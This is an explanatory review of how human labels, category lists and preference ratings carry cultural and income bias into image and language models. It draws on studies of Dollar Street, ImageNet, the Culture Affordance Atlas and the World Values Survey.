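# Cultural and regional bias in data labelling and human feedback for AI models

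## How human labels and ratings enter AI models

Most AI models that recognise images or answer questions learn in part from human judgments. Companies and researchers pay or recruit people, called raters, to name what is in a picture, mark a text as harmful or harmless, or pick the better of several answers. These judgments are culturally or regionally biased when they suit some countries, cultures and income levels better than others, and models trained on them reproduce the mismatch. The bias can come from raters' prejudices, but it can also come from the options they are given, because someone has usually decided beforehand which names they may use or which answers they can choose from.

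*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, puts a clay pot that keeps food cool under the label "refrigerator", together with cooler boxes and electric fridges. An image model that answers "pot" has described the object correctly, but its answer is wrong if the scorer keeps strictly to the label. "Pot" would have been right if the people who drew up the labels had chosen to sort objects by appearance instead of use.

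*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of users who tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some would like a reply that affirms their faith, while others would prefer a secular reminder that healing takes time. Developers normally learn about such preferences by having a model write a few answers and asking people to choose. If the model writes only secular answers, a person who wanted a religious one has to choose among those, and is recorded as preferring secular comfort.

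### Image models: category lists, labels and captions

In computer vision, labelling starts with a category list, the fixed set of names that a rater or a model may give to an object. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) reports that most public image collections began from a list of English words. The words usually came from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and the makers then searched photo sites such as Flickr for pictures that users had tagged with them. The best-known version of ImageNet has 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. Open Images has about nine million images in nearly 20,000 categories, with labels proposed by software and only a fraction of them checked by people. A classifier trained on such a collection scores every name on the list for each image and cannot return a name that isn't on it.

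The language of the search matters as well as the list. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for English nouns and then for their Hindi translations, the two sets of pictures looked different. Photographs tagged only in Hindi do not turn up in an English search, so raters never see them.

Newer models do not use a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from a very large number of images paired with text. It converts an image and a caption into two strings of numbers and measures how closely they agree. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) tested whether CLIP could recognise a toilet in a photograph by comparing the photograph with the sentence "This is a photo of a toilet". Much of the human judgment now comes from the people who wrote the captions, and paid raters play a smaller part.

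The makers of LAION, a widely used collection of images with captions, still relied on human evaluations to set a minimum CLIP score of 0.30 for treating a caption as relevant to its image. Nwatu and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the photographs from the poorest Dollar Street homes score below 0.25 against their own labels, so a filter like LAION's would remove most of them.

### Language models: example answers and preferences

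A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. Raters become involved after this, and the first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers to many kinds of request and train the model to imitate them. The writers of these examples already decide much about how the model responds, including what a considerate reply to a bereaved person sounds like.

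Developers next collect preference data, which record which of several answers a rater preferred. One or more models generate the candidate answers, typically no more than four for each request. Developers then train a separate reward model on these records to give any answer a single score, so that the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they didn't.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that score to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a learned model of preferences as replacing the reward function that a programmer would otherwise write by hand. The reward model stands in for the raters on the many answers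 they never see. Because it gives each answer one score, it puts the religious and the secular reply in the same order for every user, unless the request itself says something about the user.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a reward model, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It uses the same human input, which influences the model just as much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, compares an answer from a DPO-trained model with one from a model that shares its base but lacks the preference training. The two answers contain similar information, but the DPO answer is longer and has more structure and formatting, which people tend to favour when they compare answers. If training can pass on raters' preference for bullet points, there is no obvious reason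 why it could not also pass on their preferences about how to offer condolences.

### Dollar Street

Much of the evidence on images is based on Dollar Street, a project Anna Rosling Rönnlund conceived at Gapminder, an independent Swedish foundation that tries to correct misconceptions about global development. The project presents the world as a street, with the poorest households at one end and the richest at the other. According to Gapminder's history of the project, Rönnlund and Ola Rosling documented the first homes in 1999, one in Ludvika, Sweden, and one in the Dominican Republic.

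Accounts of who took and labelled the Dollar Street photographs vary, partly because several groups have worked on them. In 2022 Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues turned the collection into a dataset for machine learning. According to their paper, *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gapminder's photographers, some professional and some volunteers, spent up to a day in each home, often with a local "fixer" who helped gather information on what the family consumed. The families were not paid, though a photographer could leave a portrait or a toy for the children. Each photograph is tagged with household function, country, region and income. Humans in the Loop, in collaboration with Gapminder, published a separate set of labels, which its *Diversity in AI* describes as the work of trainees of the Roia Foundation in Syria. The raters in the 2019 study by DeVries and colleagues were all in the United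 States, but they only judged whether a model's answers matched the existing labels.

Dollar Street tags objects by function, which is why the clay pot appears among the refrigerators. Where a family cleans its teeth by hand, a photograph of a hand may carry the tags "hand palm" and "toothbrush", and the topic "toilet paper" includes grass, leaves and newspaper. A test on Dollar Street therefore measures both whether a model can recognise an object and whether it follows the convention of naming a makeshift object after the manufactured product. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues put the average mismatch between the label and the object in the picture at 38 percent across topics. The figure is approximate because they used a language model to find the mismatches.

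The income attached to each home is an estimate of monthly consumption, which can differ a good deal from salary. For example, it includes the value of rice that a family grows and eats. Gapminder's *How the Household's Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated* explains the calculation. Gapminder divides the household total by a number that allows for shared costs: 1 for the head of the household, 0.5 for each further adult and 0.3 for each child. The total for a couple with one child is therefore divided by 1.8 instead of 3. Gapminder then uses price comparisons from 2011 to adjust for purchasing power, because a dollar buys more in some countries than in others.

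The income figures are what each family told the photographer. Gapminder corrects some that don't fit the photos (a family with a car cannot be listed below $240 a month) and warns that the true income might well be 25 percent higher or lower, with more uncertainty for the poorest homes. The figures are accurate enough to tell a $50 household from a $3,500 one, but too rough to compare households with similar incomes.

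Published counts for *Dollar Street* differ because the collection kept growing and its users filtered it differently. DeVries and colleagues worked with photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries, in 135 classes, and dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item". The 2022 dataset has 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, under 289 topics. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues removed incomplete records, images whose licence ruled out commercial use, and images whose consent forms fell short of newer privacy rules, so the 2022 dataset is not simply the older set with additions. Gapminder's *Dollar Street* page gives 264 homes in 50 countries. Coverage is uneven in every version. The 2022 release has 4,704 images from India and 45 from Canada, so a result for Canada alone means little.

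### The World Values Survey and its map

To judge whose values a chatbot's answer reflects, researchers need a record of what people in different places value, and many use the World Values Survey. It has questioned more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* from the Policy Institute at King's. The wave that ran from 2017 to 2022 had 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, as GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* records.

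The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and largely reflects how important religion is in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The axes divide the map into four cultural quadrants.

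Sweden stood in the top right corner of the 2015 version, near Norway and Denmark. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Sweden, the extreme country* explains that this position means God has no natural place in everyday life, people do not question homosexuality or abortion, and they trust others. The institute concludes that Swedes should not assume their values are the norm.

Countries tend to move from the lower left of the map towards the upper right as their populations grow richer and better educated. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) calls this an "emancipatory moral progression", an interpretation that users of the map need not accept. Those who accept it will see less to correct in a model already in the upper right than those who read the map as only a record of differences.

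Each dot on the map is also a national average, and country is a crude stand-in for culture. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies and found that roughly 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Those studies all used a framework built around values at work, so the share may differ for values about religion or family. Taras considers income a much better guide to a person's values than nationality, as quoted in Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*. Dollar Street's creators similarly argue that homes differ more by income than by country. Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread within countries when they asked people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among chatbot answers that represented different values. In all five, a substantial share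 of participants fell into each of the four quadrants.

Language is no safer than country as a substitute for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Telling a model which culture to represent does not solve the problem either. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that models playing a member of a culture come closer to some of its subgroups than to others. Country and language remain in use mainly because they are available, since surveys sample by country and every request is in some language.

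### Where the bias comes from and what harm it does

Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, divide labelling bias into three types according to its origin:

- Instruction bias lies in the design of the task, including the labelling guidelines (the written instructions and examples that tell raters how to judge). A form that offers only "positive", "negative" and "neutral" has no place for irony or mixed feelings.
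- Annotator bias comes from the raters, who interpret identical instructions differently depending on their beliefs and background.
- Contextual and cultural bias arises when a task takes one social setting for granted. Cui and colleagues cite a gesture that can signal patience in Egypt, something positive in Greece and confrontation in Italy.

These types of bias often occur together, for instance when a uniform group of raters applies narrow guidelines to a dialect that none of them speaks. The clay pot example stems largely from the instructions, because the category list is part of the task. The example of the bereaved user is harder to classify. The guidelines may be neutral, the raters varied and their choices sincere, but raters cannot choose a religious reply if no model wrote one. For preference data, the candidate answers therefore need to be checked as a separate source of bias.

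One kind of harm that results is lower accuracy for some people. DeVries and colleagues found recognition systems about 10 percent less accurate on objects from the poorest homes than on those from the richest. Cui and colleagues describe toxicity filters that flag harmless phrases in African-American Vernacular English. In such cases, most people would usually agree on the correct answer, so researchers can count the errors and compare groups.

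The other harm is that a model presents one set of values as the default, which it may do without making a factual error. A devout user who reads that healing takes time, for example, has not received false information. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday requests to 21 language models and placed the answers on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant, which contained only 41 percent of the human participants' preference scores. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 80 to 91 percent of test cases. Random errors at that rate are very unlikely to have put all 21 models in the same quadrant, though bias in the classifying model might have contributed. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved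 towards traditional and survival values.

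## Category lists and the objects they leave out

A classifier gives the wrong name to any object missing from its category list, however clear the photograph is. ImageNet's creators described how they chose their categories and found pictures for them, in enough detail to show what was left out at each step.

### From English nouns to labelled photographs

WordNet, which dates from the 1980s, groups English words into sets of synonyms, so "auto" and "car" count as one concept. The concepts form a hierarchy in which a coffee table is a kind of table. ImageNet's makers set out to find images for WordNet's nouns. The full collection grew to 21,841 concepts and about 14 million images (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, *Towards Fairer Datasets*, 2019).

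Most researchers who use ImageNet use only the 1,000 categories from its annual competition, which began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers first picked categories at random, then dropped those they thought too obscure. What seems obscure depends on where a person lives. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. The list has no entry for the charpai, a woven cot that many people in South Asia sleep on.

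To find pictures, the team searched for each concept's synonyms on several search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the team also tried longer phrases such as "whippet dog" and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The concepts still came from WordNet, which is in English, so a Chinese query could find Chinese pictures of a teapot but could not add a Chinese object that WordNet lacked.

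Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then looked at batches of candidate images and clicked on every one that contained the object. They had a definition and a link to Wikipedia. An image entered the collection only if a convincing majority approved it. Harder categories needed more votes, so "Burmese cat" might need five raters and "cat" far fewer.

An independent group later checked images from the mammal and vehicle branches of the hierarchy and found 99.7 percent of the labels correct. The check could not measure how many suitable pictures the raters had rejected or the searches had missed.

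### What drops out at each step

The first objects left out are those with no entry in WordNet. DeVries and colleagues suggest that some clothing styles, cultural events and household items have no English word, but they do not count them. Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) provide a count in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*. They hired five native speakers each of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese, and asked them to name things commonly seen in their culture in 18 fields, such as musical instruments. They kept the most popular suggestions, provided at least two speakers had made them.

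Of the resulting 454 concepts, 21 percent were not in WordNet, ranging from 8 percent for Swahili to 30 percent for Tamil. Some may well have an English name that WordNet's compilers did not record, so the figure does not measure how many are untranslatable. The competition's 1,000 categories are only a subset of WordNet, so they leave out at least as many of the concepts.

A list can also have the right object at the wrong level of detail. Liu and colleagues compared 447 ImageNet concepts with the words people had used for the same pictures. People tended to choose more general words, such as "dog" where ImageNet has "Blenheim spaniel". The natural level also differs between cultures. English speakers called a koto, a Japanese stringed instrument, an "instrument", but Liu and colleagues expect Japanese raters to write "koto".

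Even when a word has an exact translation, the typical picture of what it names may differ between languages. In the Flickr searches by DeVries and colleagues, the English and Hindi results for "wedding" and "spices" differ visibly in clothes, settings and containers. A classifier that learns "wedding" from the English results alone therefore gets few examples of the scenes in the Hindi results.

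DeVries and colleagues chose a few representative pictures and reported no counts, so the searches are an illustration rather than a measurement. One of the Hindi "spices" pictures is credited to the account of a school at the University of Michigan, so the Hindi results don't simply show how Indian families photograph their kitchens.

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, measured the effect of language on a much larger scale. They took captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads and kitchens, from three large collections of English-captioned images, including a cleaned version of LAION. They used a language model to identify the places mentioned in the captions and match them to countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48 percent of the captions with a location, Africa for 3.8 percent and South America for 1.8 percent.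 In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4 percent.

A collector who adds Spanish captions will therefore get many more pictures of South America. But the evidence is weakest for the insides of homes. More than half of the English captions gave no location, and more than 80 percent of those for kitchens gave none.

Raters' votes can narrow the result further. Yang and colleagues point out that search engines favour the most distinctive pictures of a concept, and that raters tend to say "yes" when asked whether an image shows something. A search for "Bahamian" returns people in traditional costume, and raters approve them, although most Bahamians would not dress that way on an ordinary day.

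Requiring raters to agree on a label can exclude objects that few of them recognise. If two raters in ten recognise a chewing stick as something for cleaning teeth and the other eight see a twig, the image is rejected. Liu and colleagues suspect that ImageNet lost some cultural variation in this way, because its makers discarded images on which raters disagreed. The extent of the loss is unknown because there is no information on the raters' languages or cultures.

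### ImageNet's categories for people

The sharpest criticism of ImageNet's list concerned its "person" categories, which few researchers used. In their 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, the AI scholar Crawford and the artist Paglen examined these categories, which numbered more than 2,800. Alongside "trumpeter" and "tennis player" they found racist and misogynistic slurs, as well as labels such as "debtor", "snob" and "kleptomaniac", which nobody can determine from a photograph. These labels came from WordNet, as did the rest of ImageNet's list.

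The ImageNet team was already reviewing these categories. It withdrew the full download in January 2019, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets*, a notice on the project's website. Twelve graduate students from four countries flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories as offensive or sensitive. Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239, and only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5. The scores partly reflected what the workers knew. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

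ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 categories. Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the plan in a statement in The Art Newspaper (2019), but they doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper issues.

The removal had little effect on the models in use. It did not change the 1,000 competition categories, which include only three kinds of person (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) examined 65 models in a large public library and found that one had used the reduced version and 24 had used the 2011 original. Deleting categories also does not add the objects that the list left out.

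### Naming by form and naming by function

One remedy is to add the missing names. Another is to name objects by function instead of form. A list based on form needs separate entries for a bed, a charpai and a straw mat, while one based on function groups them as things to sleep on. It also groups a toothbrush, a chewing stick and a piece of charcoal as things for cleaning teeth.

Function can also separate objects that look alike. Dollar Street has a photograph of charcoal from a home in Malawi under "toothpaste" and another from a home in Togo under "stove/hob". Sorting by form would group the two together as charcoal, instead of putting one with toothpaste and the other with gas burners.

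Naming objects by type and naming them by use both lose information. A model whose list has "bed" but not "charpai" must label a charpai as a bed or as something less accurate. A model that has learned only "something to sleep on" will include the charpai but cannot distinguish it from a bed. An app that describes a room to a blind person would need both kinds of name. Ordinary English mixes the two, since "toothbrush" and "refrigerator" describe a use as much as a shape. This helps explain how a clay pot came to share a label with electric fridges.

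### The Culture Affordance Atlas

Nwatu and colleagues built their *Culture Affordance Atlas*, which they published in December 2025, to record both names. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a person, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. They started from the 2022 release of Dollar Street, left out 21 topics that were too subjective, and relabelled the other 270 in several steps:

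1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a short sentence on what each topic is for. "Bed" became "object that provides a place to sleep".
2. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, wrote a caption for each photograph.
3. GPT-4 read the caption and the function together and named the object that fitted both. For a photograph under "bed", the answer might be "straw mat".
4. The researchers checked entries at random and rewrote 1,458 object names by hand, including those the models had left blank.
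5. They sorted the results under seven activities from the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, such as cooking, healing and hygiene, and looked for a published source for each pairing of object and function.

The first edition has 46 functions, 288 objects and 367 pairings. About 98 percent of the references come from ethnographic publications, so there is outside evidence that people use the objects in these ways. Most pairings (89 percent) have only one reference, which shows that a practice exists but not how common it is.

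Nwatu and colleagues also asked 21 people in seven countries whether the functions fitted a sample of the photographs, and 90 percent of the answers were "yes". This checked the descriptions from the first step but not the object names, which are more error-prone because they depend on two models in succession.

#### The mismatch between labels and objects

GPT-4o compared these object names with Dollar Street's labels, which gave the average mismatch of 38 percent (38.25 before rounding). This figure combines real mislabelling, differences between the two ways of naming, and mistakes by the models, so it is not an error rate for Dollar Street. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. A straw mat labelled "bed" counts as a mismatch, although the label is right by function. The object names came from LLaVA and GPT-4, so a bad caption could also create a mismatch where the original label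 was correct.

#### Rare objects in seven datasets

Nwatu and colleagues then searched the category lists of seven image datasets for the 100 objects that appeared least often in the Atlas.

| Dataset | Categories | Rare objects covered, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 19,868 | 61 |
| LVIS | 1,230 | 28 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8 |
| Dollar Street | 291 | 5 |
| COCO | 80 | 2 |
| YFCC100M (artifacts) | 325 | 1 |
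| GeoDE | 40 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the objects were in none of the lists, among them the charpai, the clay pot, the bindi and tooth powder. Much of the difference between datasets comes from the size of their lists, and the ImageNet figure refers to the 1,000 competition categories, not the full 21,841. GeoDE collected photographs from different regions of the world to test how well models perform in each, but it covers only 40 kinds of object, so its geographic range does not help with objects that have no category, such as the charpai.

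The table is weaker evidence about culture than it first appears. "Rare" here means rare in the Atlas, and the 34 missing objects also include LED lights, laundry pods, shaving foam and electric heaters, whose absence doesn't suggest that a culture was neglected. Some objects are missing only because of wording. Nwatu and colleagues note that "perfume" might stand in for "fragrance", and that "stove" would cover a clay stove, though with less detail. The result supports the claim that category lists have large gaps, but showing that the gaps mainly affect poor or non-Western households would require sorting the 100 objects by who uses them.

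### Do function labels help poorer households?

Nwatu and colleagues tested whether describing objects by function would narrow the gap between image models' performance on photographs from richer and poorer homes. They used an existing model, CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, and compared its results when given the Dollar Street topic and when given the matching function.

In one test, CLIP's scores rose with household income under both kinds of caption, but the slope was 0.002 with functions and 0.004 with topics. A flatter slope does not necessarily mean better recognition. For example, the caption "a photograph" would probably fit every picture about equally well, which would remove the income gap without identifying anything.

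The other test, image retrieval, is closer to recognition. CLIP ranks all the photographs in Dollar Street by how well they match a topic's caption. If the collection has 100 photographs of stoves, recall is the share of CLIP's top 100 that show stoves. With function captions, the gap in recall between the richer and poorer halves of the photographs narrowed by a median of 6 percentage points across topics, far more than chance would explain. With SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, it narrowed by 11 points.

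However, overall recall fell. A gap can narrow because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. In an invented example, a new caption lowers recall from 50 to 38 percent for rich homes and from 30 to 24 percent for poor ones. The gap shrinks by 6 points, but recall is worse for both groups. A 6-point narrowing therefore does not on its own show an improvement for poorer households.

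Given the function caption "an object that cleans dishes", CLIP returned plates and cutlery, apparently because it responded to the noun "dishes" and not to the whole phrase. But with other function captions, it found stoves, couches and water sources from poor households that it had missed with topic captions.

Captions that combined an object's name with its function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. With these captions, the link between income and CLIP's scores almost disappeared. Recall rose markedly for the poorer half of the photographs and fell slightly for the richer half. This is the paper's strongest result for poorer households, and it supports adding an object's function to its name instead of replacing the name.

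Dollar Street labels objects by function, so part of the gain from function captions may come from giving the model that convention rather than from helping it recognise the object. The same caption might not help on a test where the correct label was "clay pot". Nwatu and colleagues only changed the captions they gave to trained models, so it is also unclear whether a model trained on function labels from the start would do better.

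### Models that answer in free text

Many current models can describe a picture in their own words, so no category list prevents them from writing "charpai". The Atlas depends on this ability, because most of its object names began as LLaVA captions. But to use the word, a model must have been trained on suitable pictures paired with it, and its training captions have the geographical imbalance that Basu and colleagues measured.

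Researchers can also bring in a category list when they score answers to open questions. *See It from My Perspective* (2024) asked models "What object is in this image?" in English and Chinese, but scored the answers against Dollar Street's 289 labels, which a graduate student translated into Chinese by hand. If a model answers "straw mat", someone must still decide whether that counts as "bed".

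Recent tests suggest that the difficulty goes beyond scoring. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review, cites several in which models struggled with food, dress and artifacts from different parts of the world. The models had particular trouble with local objects that were rare in the training data.

In *Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models described 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. An image generator then drew each object from its description alone, and another model named the object's culture from the drawing. If a description keeps only what is typical of a culture, the drawing should be easy to assign to that culture but hard to match to the original object.

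The results fit that pattern. The recognising model identified the recorded culture for 55 to 59 percent of the drawings, depending on which model had written the description, and for 52 percent of the original photographs. For three of the five describing models, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The recognising model identified the particular object from only 0.49 percent of the drawings and 2.67 percent of the photographs, so it was poor at this task even when given the original photographs.

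A comparison with museum curators on 230 of the objects gives firmer support. The curators' texts pointed to a particular object in 33 percent of cases, compared with 8 to 13 percent for the models' texts. Curators had the museum's records to work from, which explains some of the difference.

Accuracy also varied by region. The recogniser assigned 86 percent of the drawings of East Asian objects to the correct region, but only 33 percent of the drawings of objects from the Americas, which it often misclassified as European. The gap was nearly the same for the photographs (80 and 25 percent), so the descriptions neither created it nor did much to close it.

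The study tested museum pieces rather than household goods, and the image generator may have added typical features that the descriptions never mentioned. All five models that wrote the descriptions date from 2025, and newer ones may keep more detail. Still, the study identifies an error that a test based on a category list would miss. A model can name an object's culture correctly, in fluent prose, and still leave out most of what distinguishes it from others of its kind.

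## Object recognition in rich and poor households

A model can misname an object even when its category list has a word for it. Soap, sofas and toilets have ordinary English names, but image models recognise them less reliably in photographs of poor homes than of rich ones. The cause could be the labels researchers score the models against, the images developers trained them on, or the scenes themselves, which may be darker or more cluttered. Studies since 2019 have partly separated these causes.

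### The 2019 test of commercial systems

DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested the image recognition services that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai offered in February 2019, along with an open model trained only on public images. They used all six systems to identify what was in 20,455 Dollar Street photographs from 117 classes.

Each system returned a ranked list of names. A rater looked at the photograph and decided whether any of the first five matched the Dollar Street label. The rule is generous, since a system can give four wrong names and still score. The score also depends on what the rater accepts as a match, and all the raters were in the United States. DeVries and colleagues thought this had very little effect on the results but gave no figure for it.

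Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10 percent lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500. (The paper's introduction mistakenly calls this a lower "error rate", but the results section gives the figure for accuracy.) Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The paper marks the country figure as absolute but does not specify whether the 10 percent is also in percentage points.

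Poor homes in Dollar Street are mostly in poor countries, so the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes might have reflected differences between countries. To check, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 2,221 photographs from India, and accuracy again rose with income. Each income group had only about 200 photographs, too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that income matters even within one country.

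The paper's best-known example is a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled the soap as food, and none made a guess related to washing. Microsoft's five guesses were "food", "cheese", "bread", "cake" and "sandwich". Amazon's guesses included "burger", and IBM's included "turmeric".

The paper compares this with a photograph of soap from a British home with a monthly income of $1,890. The systems did better, but mostly by recognising the room. Microsoft's guesses included "toilet" and "sink", Clarifai's "faucet" and "lavatory", and Google's "bathroom accessory". Of the five commercial systems, only IBM's named soap, with "soap dispenser" as its fifth guess.

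The object in the Nepal photograph is soap under any naming convention, so the label did not cause the error. The systems' training data may have included few pictures of soap like it, or the photograph may have lacked a sink or tap to suggest what it was. One pair of photographs can't show which mattered more.

### CLIP and GPT-4V

CLIP, which has no fixed category list, also does worse on photographs from poor homes. In a 2023 study, Nwatu and colleagues divided the Dollar Street photographs into four equal groups by household income. CLIP's average score for the match between a photograph and its label was 0.233 in the poorest group, with incomes up to $195 a month, and 0.250, 0.257 and 0.256 in the next three. Most of the rise was between the two poorest groups.

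The difference is larger in retrieval. When CLIP searched the collection for each topic, it missed 86.5 percent of the relevant photographs from the poorest group. For toilet paper, it found 7.3 percent of the photographs from the poorest homes and 86.5 percent of those from the richest. Toilet paper is an extreme case because the poorest homes' photographs of it include grass and leaves, but 137 of the 199 topics with photographs from all four groups showed a similar pattern.

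Some of CLIP's successes in poor homes are also doubtful. It gave relatively high scores to photographs for the topic "get water" that showed a lake or a puddle, apparently because it matched the photographs to the word "water" and not to the activity.

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, found that CLIP's accuracy fell by 25.7 percent from high-income to low-income homes, again counting a prediction as correct if any of the model's top five answers was right. Most of the other models they tested had comparable drops, although the models differed in design, training method and training set size.

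The problem extends to whole rooms. Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024), in *Digital divides in scene recognition*, tested models on about 1,200 Dollar Street photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. Three older networks trained on a standard collection of scenes named the room correctly in 21 to 33 percent of the photographs, compared with 53 to 55 percent of that collection's own test images.

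They also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about pictures in free text. They grouped countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

| Country's level of development | Correct room | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% |
| High | 79% | 15% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% |

Once Greene and colleagues accounted for family income, the country's level of development no longer made a significant difference. This agrees with the result from India.

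Many of GPT-4V's failures were answers such as "room" or "dwelling", which are true but of little use. The model may have given general answers because it had low confidence in more specific ones, or because OpenAI had trained it to avoid insulting descriptions of people's homes. The older networks included at least one of nine insulting terms, such as "jail cell", "slum" or "landfill", in their top five labels for 27 percent of the photographs, and did so more often for poorer homes. GPT-4V used such terms for 3 percent of the photographs from the least developed countries and for none from the most developed.

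### How much is due to the labels

Labels can distort test results in two ways. People in different regions may use the same word for different things, so a model that follows American usage fails on a photograph that a Nigerian family labelled correctly by its own standards. The collection may also follow a convention that few people anywhere would expect, such as labelling grass "toilet paper".

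Gustafson and colleagues have the best evidence on the first possibility. Ten raters in South East Asia examined about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs and could object to any label. They objected to 2,476, or 18.1 percent. The researchers then showed the disputed photographs to new raters on several continents. (The main text counts 79 raters in six countries, and the appendix 44 in five.)

Raters from the photograph's own region rejected 49.1 percent of the disputed labels, slightly more than the 46.8 percent rejected by raters from elsewhere. If the disputes came from regional differences in word use, raters from the same region should have rejected fewer, especially since, according to Gustafson and colleagues, the households had supplied the labels themselves.

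This is strong evidence against regional differences in naming explaining much of the gap, but the regions are whole continents. According to the appendix, the only African raters were nine people in Nigeria, who stood in for households in Malawi and Burkina Faso as well. The check also compared regions, not incomes, and people who do paid labelling work may have little in common with a family living on $50 a month.

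Raters everywhere rejected nearly half of the disputed labels, so the result does not rule out labelling problems. They most often rejected the labels for toilet paper (88.4 percent), refrigerators (83.5 percent) and toothbrushes (79.3 percent), and least often those for medication (10 percent). Dollar Street tends to name makeshift objects after the manufactured product, which affects the first three classes. This could considerably widen the recognition gap between income groups, because makeshift objects are more common in poor homes. Low-income photographs make up only about 18 percent of the collection, so a few hundred odd labels among them would noticeably lower the group's score. Nwatu and colleagues improved recognition by adding objects' functions to captions, which fits this explanation.

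Naming can also affect which photographs enter a collection. GeoDE contains 61,940 photographs that people in six world regions took on request. At first, the organisers received too few photographs of stoves. According to Nwatu and colleagues, some contributors did not think of what they cooked on as a "stove", and the shortage eased once the organisers clarified the definition. Checking existing labels, as Gustafson and colleagues did, cannot reveal which photographs are missing.

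### How much is due to the training images

Researchers can measure the effect of training images by training the same model on different collections and comparing the results. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did this in *No Filter* with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They made three versions of a very large set of images and captions from the web. The first kept only the pairs with English captions, as the developers of CLIP and several other models had done. The second kept captions in all languages, and the third had the same worldwide images as the second, with the captions translated into English. The researchers trained each model on 10 billion pairs, and trained three models on each version to see how much the results varied by chance.

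The English-only model recognised 29.9 percent of the objects in homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4 percent in homes with more than about $2,000, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Removing the English filter and using the translated worldwide data narrowed the gap by about a sixth, to 27.4 points. Average accuracy on Dollar Street also rose, from 48.5 to 50.0 percent, so the gap did not narrow merely because the model got worse at recognising objects in rich homes.

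Translating the captions seems to have mattered, as well as choosing images more widely. With the worldwide images and their original captions, average accuracy on Dollar Street was 48.8 percent, too close to the English-only result to count as a difference. The test gave object names in English, which favoured models trained on English text.

The filter remains popular because it improves scores on the tests developers watch most closely. On ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, the English-only model scored 70.4 percent and the model trained on translated worldwide data scored 68.2 percent. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would therefore choose the English-only model, even though it does worse in poor homes.

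Pouget and colleagues partly resolved this conflict by training a model on the translated worldwide data, then briefly on English data alone. The model matched the English-only model on ImageNet and was still better at recognising landmarks around the world. Starting with English data and adding the rest at the end worked less well.

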